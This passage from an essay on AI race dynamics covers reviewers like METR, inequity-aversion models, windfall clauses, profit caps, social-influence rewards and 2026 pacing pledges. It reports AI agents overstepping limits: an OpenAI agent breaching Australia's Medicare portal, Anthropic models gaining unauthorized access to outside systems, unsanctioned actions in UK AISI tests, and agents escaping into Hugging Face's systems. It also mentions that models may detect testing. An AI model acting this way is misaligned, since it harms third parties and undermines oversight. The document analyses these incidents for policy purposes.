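The public instead gets METR's judgment and a statement of whether that judgment depended on redacted material. This shifts the question from whether the public can trust the developer to whether it can trust the reviewer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The first two objections have some merit. METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

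METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that controls a reviewer's access can end it when the findings matter most.

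A single reviewer with similar access to several companies would be the closest equivalent to the on-screen bars in Cleanup. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Incidents that developers found late

Companies do not always know their own record. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events from documents tabled in parliament:

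| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
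| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the breach at a press conference | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, so for up to 54 days the breach could not affect its reputation. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before the Australian government did. The agency that ran the portal had not noticed the intrusion either. Albanese criticized both the delay and the use of a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Unlike a dirty river, a breached system can look normal to the people who depend on it.

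By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). That number is of little use for comparing OpenAI with a company that has published none.

Anthropic also overlooked an incident, as it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but it missed a fourth, from January. It came across the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer can evidently help a company find problems it had missed, whatever the reviewer concludes.

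Outsiders who run their own tests do not have to wait for a company's disclosures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, gives the count as nine of 43 runs. Such tests produce evidence that can be attributed to a particular company, and compared across companies if the institute tests all their models the same way. However, they cover only the model's behaviour, not how carefully a company works when nobody is testing.

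### Who rewards a good record?

McKee's agents didn't need others to reward a good reputation, because the designer had built a penalty for a poor one into their own rewards. Some people who run AI companies surely care about their reputation too, but a company under competitive pressure will usually need someone to reward it for a good record. In the two-company race, a reputation for safety would have to be worth as much as the expected fine needed to deter the company, or about 26 against a Safe rival when the setback risk is 0.3.

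Customers could supply part of this. Askell and colleagues describe the standard economic argument, in which buyers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, so companies that expect to deal with the same buyers for years invest in safety. This requires both companies and customers to have accurate information about risk. Customers who learn about risks only from accidents may be hurt first, and customers have little reason to respond to harm to other people.

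Staff know more than customers do and sometimes act on it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. But Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, blames competition for pushing every leading company to underinvest in safety, and says that the problem is not one particular company. If that is right, it is a reason to worry about the industry, but it gives a careful company no advantage over a careless one. (The move also illustrates why METR has both expertise and social ties to the companies it reviews.)

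Investors seem unlikely to be a strong separate influence. They share in the prize and lose money in a setback, so in the two-company game their interests match the company's, and they would favor Unsafe conduct whenever it pays the company. They would push for more caution only if they also owned shares in rivals or worried about lawsuits and regulation that the company's managers had underestimated.

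Governments have the most to offer developers, including contracts, lighter supervision and permission to operate, but their reactions are often too broad to reward a good record. After the Medicare breach, Albanese ordered an urgent review and said its findings would inform legislation on AI standards. Such a law may well be a good idea, but it would bind careful developers along with OpenAI. The prospect of shared regulation gives developers a reason to care about one another's conduct, but little reason to behave better than the others.

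A company can try to earn trust by doing things that a careless one would find too expensive. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed actions that had cost Anthropic money, among them strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. Observers have no intrinsic reward formula to consult, so even an expensive precaution leaves room for doubt about what a company will do when the price is higher. (Amodei also hopes such acts will move rivals, which is a different mechanism.)

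### How much trust does cooperation need?

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, identify five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: the companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, and gain little from exploiting a rival that cooperates. Among other strategies, they recommend opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight.

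The two-company race gives an idea of how much trust would be needed. In a new calculation from its payoffs, again for companies that are always Safe or always Unsafe, a company should choose Safe only if it is confident enough that its rival will:

| Setback risk p | Confidence needed that the rival is Safe |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | No level is enough |
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 19% |

Trust can determine whether developers cooperate when the race is a stag hunt, but trust alone has no effect when the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

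The main objection is that safety effort is easier to display than to verify. Suppose half of all rivals are Safe, and that 90% of Safe companies can produce an impressive safety report, but so can 60% of Unsafe ones. A company that sees such a report should be 60% confident that its rival is Safe, which is too little at a setback risk of 0.6. If an independent reviewer with good access would also approve 90% of Safe companies but only 30% of Unsafe ones, confidence after a favorable review rises to 75%, which is enough.

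The objection is therefore an argument for better inspection, and Askell and colleagues would presumably agree. But it does count against treating the amount a company publishes as a measure of its care. Inspection also has limits that better access would not remove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. An inspector who saw everything Anthropic sees would still share that uncertainty. (Verifying an agreement between rivals is harder again, since either may want to hide a violation.)

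### Taking turns when the lead is the prize

Identifiable players in Cleanup could take turns cleaning the river because they gave up little by doing so. A player who cleaned for 20 steps more than the group average collected about 19 fewer apples than average, in a game where each player earned about 245 points per episode. The river also stayed clean for a while afterwards, so the cleaner could go back and share the benefit.

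The two companies in the race could also take turns being Safe, with one Safe and the other Unsafe in each round. They would be level after every even round, but after every odd round the company that was Safe second would be half a step ahead. The race ends after an odd round about 56% of the time, so the company that agreed to be Safe first would lose the whole prize more often than not. If the race continued, the leader could also refuse to take its turn and stay ahead. Reputation would prevent this only if it were very valuable to the leader and still mattered after the leader had won.

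Rotation is more plausible for work that helps everyone and hardly affects who is ahead. Developers could take turns testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or building safety tools that all of them can use. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint research of this kind. Turns would probably become irregular once the work required a company's best researchers or much of its computing power, because the company would fall behind while it waited for its rivals to take their turns.

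## Inequity aversion: guilt at being ahead and envy at being behind

McKee's agents compared how much each of them had cleaned. Rival developers can rarely compare their safety work that way, but they can more easily see each other's revenue and market share. An inequity-averse agent needs only that information, because its guilt at being ahead and envy at being behind depend only on what everyone earns.

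### The Fehr–Schmidt function

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the usual formula in 1999. For player i in a group of N:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, and each sum runs over the other players. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and α is the weight on envy. The second adds up how far others are behind, and β is the weight on guilt. Suppose a player earns 20 while the other four earn 30, 20, 10 and 10. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the player loses 2.5 to envy and 2.5 to guilt, which leaves 15.

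Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α should be larger than β. Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

The formula assumes that all payoffs arrive together. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents collect apples at different steps, so a step-by-step comparison would make an agent guilty whenever it happened to eat while the others were walking. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

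eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls how fast old rewards fade. Every agent sees everyone's total at each step, and the envy and guilt terms use these totals in place of the payoffs.

The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The guilt weight has a larger effect than its size suggests, because an apple stays in the total for many steps. If γλ were 0.95, for example, one apple's contributions would add up to 20 over time. For an agent already ahead of the other four, the guilt from one more apple would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the reward for the apple.

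### Guilt cleaned the river and envy guarded the orchard

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected far more apples than selfish learners did, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt gives agents a clear signal to clean, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat and so is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt.

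Guilt worked only when most of the group had it. In Hughes and colleagues' analysis of short-term payoffs, a defector's guilt grows with the share of cooperators it leaves behind. When there are few cooperators, the extra apples from defecting outweigh the guilt. A selfish agent among guilty ones feels no guilt and can stay in the apple field while they clean. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

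In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, because whether taking an apple does harm depends on which apples are left nearby, and this changes too quickly for guilt to be a reliable signal. Envy helped much more. One envious agent with a fining beam was enough to get this benefit, though the fines cancelled out much of the reward from the harvest.

Under this formula, an envious agent can gain by punishing a rival who is ahead. Suppose one rival's running total is 4 apples higher and the envy weight is 5. The envious agent then loses 5 × 4/4 = 5 points at every step. Fining the rival lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and the rival's total by 50, so the envy disappears for many steps. Envy gives the punisher a private reason to do what benefits the whole group, so the second-order free-rider problem does not arise.

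Envy did nothing for Cleanup. A fine may drive an agent out of the apple field, but it doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

To find out why inequity aversion works, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal after the event that caused it. The benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest, so the timing seems to matter as much as the motive. Inequity aversion gives agents an early warning because a rival's lead shows up long before the orchard collapses.

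Another of their experiments tested envy without a commons to protect. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with half as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed any apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples, because an envious agent benefits from anything that narrows the gap. In Harvest, envy protected the orchard only because the agents that got ahead were the ones that overpicked and the envious agent had a beam to stop them.

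### How much guilt would stop a racer?

The function also applies to the two-company race. The calculations here are new and simplified. They again use expected totals, computed from Pham and colleagues' payoffs, for companies that are always Safe or always Unsafe.

At a setback risk of 0.3, a lone Unsafe company expects 85.1 and its Safe rival 5.4, a lead of 79.7. If both are Safe, each expects 59 and neither has a lead. A company with guilt weight β therefore stays Safe against a Safe rival if 85.1 − 79.7β is no more than 59. This requires β to be at least about 0.33, which means the company counts each point of its lead as a loss of about a third of a point. Comparing actual outcomes instead of averages lowers this threshold only slightly, to 0.32.

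The table shows what happens with weights of 0.5:

| Company's preferences | Gain from racing if rival is Safe | Gain from racing if rival is Unsafe | Confidence in rival needed to stay Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 26 | 42 | No level is enough |
| Guilt only | −14 | 42 | 75% |
| Envy only | 26 | 82 | No level is enough |
| Guilt and envy | −14 | 82 | 86% |

Guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Guilt has no effect on a company whose rival is Unsafe, because racing too would not put that company ahead. A guilty company that stays Safe against a selfish rival gets a payoff of 5.4, much like the guilty agents that cleaned while others ate.

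Envy makes the AI race worse. Companies have no equivalent of the beam that agents in commons games use to punish each other, so a company that falls behind can reduce its envy only by going faster. Envy helps a group when it leads members to punish overuse, but otherwise it leads them to imitate whoever is ahead.

The guilt a company needs to keep it from racing also depends on the number of companies. At a setback risk of 0.4, the threshold is 0.21 with two companies and 0.70 with five, because a company that races alone has more of the prize to gain when there are five.

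### A company has no feelings

A model of guilty agents could apply to companies even though companies do not feel guilt. As far as anyone knows, the agents in the orchard do not feel it either. The program subtracts a number from their reward when they are ahead. A contract, tax or corporate charter could subtract money from a company in the same circumstances, which would have the same effect if the company seeks profit.

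The objection points to a real difference. A simulated agent cannot edit its own reward, but a company's owners can often change its charter, and they have the most reason to do so when the company is about to win. Each proposed counterpart to guilt therefore has to pass two tests: it must take more from a company as its lead grows, and the company must be unable to get out of it.

Many plans to share AI wealth fail the first test. If both companies give away 5% of whatever they earn, then at a risk of 0.3 the expected total from racing against a Safe rival falls from 85.1 to 80.9, and the total from staying Safe falls from 59 to 56. Racing still earns more, as it would at any flat rate below 100%, because a flat share shrinks every outcome in the same proportion.

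A cap works much better. If no company could keep more than 84, a lone racer would expect at most 0.7 × 84, or just under 59, and would do slightly better by staying Safe. A careful company that shares the prize would never reach the cap. A progressive levy that took 60% of everything a company made above 59 would also remove the advantage of racing against a Safe rival.

### Windfall clauses

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a progressive levy that companies would impose on themselves. A company would promise, well before it had any serious prospect of such wealth, to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share rises with the company's profits relative to the output of the whole world:

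| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. The top rate of 50% is not far below the 60% that the race game requires, but it applies only to a company with profits above a tenth of world output. For any smaller winner, the clause is much too weak to discourage racing in this way. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause for other reasons, mainly to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality.

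In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a second way a windfall clause could make a race safer. In their model, each company chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest company wins, and an accident destroys the value of the technology for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory. At e = 0, a rival's victory is as good as winning, and at e = 1 it is as bad as an accident. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader's development is safe with probability Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

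With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, that probability is 40%. Suppose both companies have pledged half the prize to good causes, and a donation has an enmity of only 0.2 because even the loser values what the money does. Losing then matters less to each company, so they race less hard and the probability rises to 72%. The clause makes the race safer by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. It would change nothing if companies thought the donations were as bad as a disaster. Shrinking the prize has no effect by itself, for the same reason that a flat share has no effect in the two-company race.

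Bova and colleagues also find that companies would often gain by signing the clause, and more so when the race is more dangerous. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. This protects signatories from losing out as guilty agents do in a selfish group, but it also lets any one company block the clause by refusing. Without such a condition, investors would prefer companies that had not signed, according to a discussion headed *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*. The clause could then make it more likely that a careless company wins.

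No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would permit one, because courts judge a promise by its expected value when the company makes it, and the chance of a windfall is small. This argument gets weaker as windfalls become more likely. *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists several differences in law that could make a clause harder to enforce for British companies. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might also use accounting tricks or refuse to pay, and that the clause probably isn't enough on its own.

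Another worry is that the winner's managers would gain power over the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit these managers, who would otherwise have to answer to shareholders for the money. If so, a clause could nominally reduce the company's lead while increasing what its chief executive stands to gain from winning. An independent trust, set up before anyone knows who will win, would partly address this.

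### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI used to have something close to a strong guilt term. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who had reached the cap had no financial reason to want OpenAI to earn more from winning the race.

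eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that the company's October 2025 restructuring removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary stock and share proportionally in any increase in value. When the company restructured, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also receives more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

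In the race game, the Foundation's 26% is a flat share and gives OpenAI no reason to slow down. Only the Foundation's right to further shares takes a larger fraction from the other owners as the company becomes more successful. Critics have mostly objected to the amount the nonprofit gave up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, complained that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. For safety, the change in the form of the nonprofit's stake seems to matter more than the amount, because even a much larger flat share would have left the investors better off racing.

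It is hard to say whether the cap ever made OpenAI more careful. A limit of 100 times is so high that it would have mattered only after an enormous success, although developers race for that kind of success. The cap also applied to investors' returns, and the people running a developer may want other things. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and a cap on profit doesn't reduce that attraction.

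The Foundation could in principle restrain the company in other ways, since it appoints the company's directors. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI is now on a path to a stock market listing, which The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* predicts will increase the pressure to make money for shareholders. The restructuring had already removed the cap, which was OpenAI's strongest commitment of this kind.

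### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic made its pledge shortly before its own listing in November 2026. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the company promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and said the stake could grow with the company. They report that Anthropic has said little about which causes or organizations the fund will support, except that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

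The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). The pledge does badly on both tests because it is a flat share and Anthropic keeps control of it. It could still do a great deal of good, since 5% of a company worth more than a trillion dollars is over $50 billion, but it probably won't make Anthropic less eager to finish first.

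### Promises to help a rival win

A developer that is behind can also respond by dropping out of the race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

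This is roughly the opposite of envy, because the company behind helps the leader instead of chasing it. Its effect could be as large as that of excluding the last rival, which lowers the setback risk at which Safe is the better choice from 0.51 to 0.07.

But the promise binds OpenAI to very little. OpenAI decides whether another project is close, whether it is careful and whether it shares OpenAI's values, and no rival has a contract it could enforce. Two developers that each believe they are more careful than the other could both make this promise in good faith and keep racing. The Charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which the parties would have to negotiate when the race is most tense.

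OpenAI's commitment has also weakened in practice. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out the company's current principles, does not mention it. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which is a much smaller step than dropping out of the race.

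*People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026) describes competition as a protection against concentrated power, which is a serious argument for the change. If every other developer helped the leader, one organization would control the technology, and its rivals would have given up their means of checking it. A promise to assist therefore needs some assurance about how the winner will use its position. The 2018 text covered this only by requiring the winner to share OpenAI's values.

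### Envy between states

Scholars of international relations say that a state cares about relative gains when it judges its outcome by comparing it with a rival's. This concern is stronger than envy because the state dislikes being behind and also enjoys being ahead, which makes its guilt weight negative. A state that is only envious would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, since neither leaves it behind and restraint is safer.

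Suppose two states play the race game, and each adds half a point to its payoff for every point it is ahead and subtracts half a point for every point it is behind. At a setback risk of 0.3, the gain from racing against a Safe rival rises from 26 to 66, and against an Unsafe one from 42 to 82. Restraint is the best reply to restraint only when the setback risk exceeds 0.66, compared with 0.51 for states that care only about their own payoff. Enmity has a similar effect in Bova and colleagues' model. With the same gap in capability as before, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance that development is safe from 40% to 20%.

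In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an executive order that would have asked AI companies to show certain models to the government before release. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) summarized his stated reason as not wanting to get in the way of the country's lead over China. That may not have been his real reason, and the order might have had other faults. Still, the postponement is an example of what the model predicts, which is that a state that values its lead will give up a precaution because of its position relative to a rival.

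Envious agents protected the orchard by giving up some of their own reward to fine agents that overpicked. Export controls on chips do not protect safety in the same way, because a Chinese developer cannot avoid them by developing AI more carefully.

Sharing the benefits of AI across borders might reduce relative-gains concerns. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as a main advantage of a windfall clause over a tax, which one government would collect and mostly spend at home. The plans being discussed in the United States look more like the tax. Trump has hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Elon Musk has promised every child in America a share of SpaceX (The National, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*). Such plans may make AI more popular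 with Americans, but they give China no reason to worry less about losing.

Even generous transfers abroad would address only part of the problem. A government that fears a rival's military advantage is unlikely to accept money as compensation for it, because the rival could stop paying once it had the advantage.

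## Social influence: rewarding agents for changing what others do

Agents with guilt or envy terms in their reward have to observe what everyone else earns. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tests an intrinsic reward that depends only on what others do. An agent earns it when its action changes another agent's behaviour. The corresponding hope for AI is that one developer's restraint will lead others to hold back without a fine or a contract.

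### How influence becomes a reward

Suppose agent k has just acted and agent j is about to respond. The influence reward compares j's behaviour now with its average behaviour:

1. Take the probability of each action open to j, given what k did.
2. Imagine that k had acted differently, and work out the probabilities j would have had then. Repeat this for several of k's other possible actions.
3. Average the results, weighting each by how likely k was to act that way. The average describes how j would behave if it ignored k.
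4. Measure the gap between j's actual probabilities and the average. The wider the gap, the more k earns.

With a for an action and s for what j observes, the reward sums these gaps over all the other agents:

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of each actual probability multiplied by the logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding average probability. An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its game reward and c, and the designer chooses both weights.

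For example, suppose one agent can see the apple field and either walks or stands still, each half the time. A second agent heads for the field with probability 0.9 if the first walks and 0.1 if it stands still, so its average probability of heading there is 0.5. When the first agent walks, its reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the second agent headed for the field half the time whatever the first one did, the first agent's reward would be zero.

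Rarer actions earn more each time. If the first agent walks only a fifth of the time, it earns 0.92 for walking and 0.08 for standing still. But its average reward falls to 0.25, so standing still most of the time and walking occasionally is not the best strategy. Averaged over many steps, the reward approximates the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much an observer could learn about one agent's action from seeing the other's.

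The formula does not measure whether the change benefits anyone. If the second agent fled the field with probability 0.9 whenever the first agent walked, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, the first agent would still earn a reward of 0.37.

### Three experiments in the two orchards

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Harvest and Cleanup. They compared agents rewarded for influence with ordinary selfish learners, and with learners that had the same extra information or equipment but no such reward.

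In the basic version, only some agents were influencers. They acted first, and the program calculated their reward using direct access to the other agents' policies. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Letting agents see one another's actions helped by itself, but adding the influence reward eventually helped significantly more.

In one Cleanup group, the lone influencer moved only to go after an apple and then stopped, while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples. An agent that saw the influencer moving could therefore infer that there was an apple out of view. When it stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

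The second experiment gave every agent a message channel. At each step an agent sent one of a few symbols, which the others received at the next step. The part of the agent that chose symbols earned the influence reward, while the part that chose movements earned only the reward for apples. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol-choosing part no reward for apples.

In the third experiment, each agent learned its own model of the others by watching them, and used that model to estimate its own influence on them. This makes the experiment more relevant to companies, which can watch their rivals but cannot see how they make decisions.

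| Collective reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned models of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat selfish learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learning curves use the best settings found by a random search, with five random seeds each. Influence agents had more settings to tune than selfish learners, which may have inflated their results somewhat, but they kept their advantage when Jaques and colleagues averaged over the five best settings. Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because an orchard is easier to sustain with one fewer harvester.

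### When influence is useful to the party that responds

In a further test, one agent was trapped in a box while another could either open it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box. Influence agents opened it in 88% of episodes, since releasing the trapped agent changes what it does. An influence agent that could also lock the box might well have learned to do that too, so opening it isn't clear evidence of kindness.

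Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another through its actions in a non-cooperative way. They argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore them. It learns to respond only if doing so brings it more apples, so a message can change behaviour only if it contains something useful. This fits their data from 100 combinations of settings and seeds, in which agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, rising above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps.

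The argument depends on repeated encounters, as they note. An agent that sends false messages loses its listeners over time, but in a single encounter it might gain by lying. Older work on "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send, found that such messages carry less information as the two sides' interests diverge. Rival developers have sharply divergent interests and may get few chances to learn whom to believe.

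### Influence, reputation and leading by example

Even a newcomer's first act can influence others, because influence, unlike reputation, does not depend on a record of past conduct. Leading by example is narrower than influence because it succeeds only if others do what the leader did. If a company slows down and its rival responds by speeding up to overtake it, the company has influenced the rival but has not succeeded in leading by example.

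A company that sets an example can reassure its rival that it will hold back. In the two-company race, suppose one company visibly commits to Safe before the other chooses. At a setback risk of 0.6, the second company expects a payoff of 59 if it follows and 49 if it races, so it follows. At a risk of 0.3, racing has the higher expected payoff even against a Safe rival, so the second company races and the first is left with 5.4.

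Setting an example can also reveal information about the danger, much as the influencer's walk revealed an apple. A rival that believes the risk is 0.3 might raise its estimate to 0.6 if a well-informed competitor suddenly stopped, and it would then benefit from stopping too. This works only if the rival thinks the competitor has information the rival lacks.

### What developers said and did in 2026

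In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An updated version lists 1,386 signatories. No company committed itself to anything because, according to the statement, each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where each side needs to know that the other would prefer mutual restraint.

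*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. on September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within about an hour, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the clearest case of one developer's example leading another to make a promise, though the measure need not slow either of them down much.

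Measuring Amodei's influence on the others requires knowing what they would have said without his essay. Musk's support was the biggest surprise, since he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman's position is harder to attribute to Amodei, since Altman had said in an interview the day before the essay appeared that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The companies also faced the same outside pressures, including a public warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and a Congress newly interested in regulation before the midterm elections, and their separate reactions to those pressures could look like influence on one another.

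On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment.

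Only hours later, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The timing suggests a response, but Altman had already agreed in September that the frontier needed pacing. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has also taken employees through three pacing proposals discussed in the industry, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. No rival appears to have announced a training delay of its own by early December.

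Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. This may have reassured customers, but it gave rivals little new information about danger. OpenAI's accident, in which its agents escaped into Hugging Face's systems, seems to have done more to change how rivals saw the danger. The September essay gives it as one of two reasons why Amodei had come to favour a slower pace, along with the fact that AI was speeding up AI research.

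### How much restraint was there to copy?

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group considers this a slight underestimate. Anthropic held back one training run but did not stop its research.

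Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that developers keep up the wait as AI takes over more AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

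| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research will speed up, but the ranking seems plausible because a wait that applies to every new model should matter more than one late start.

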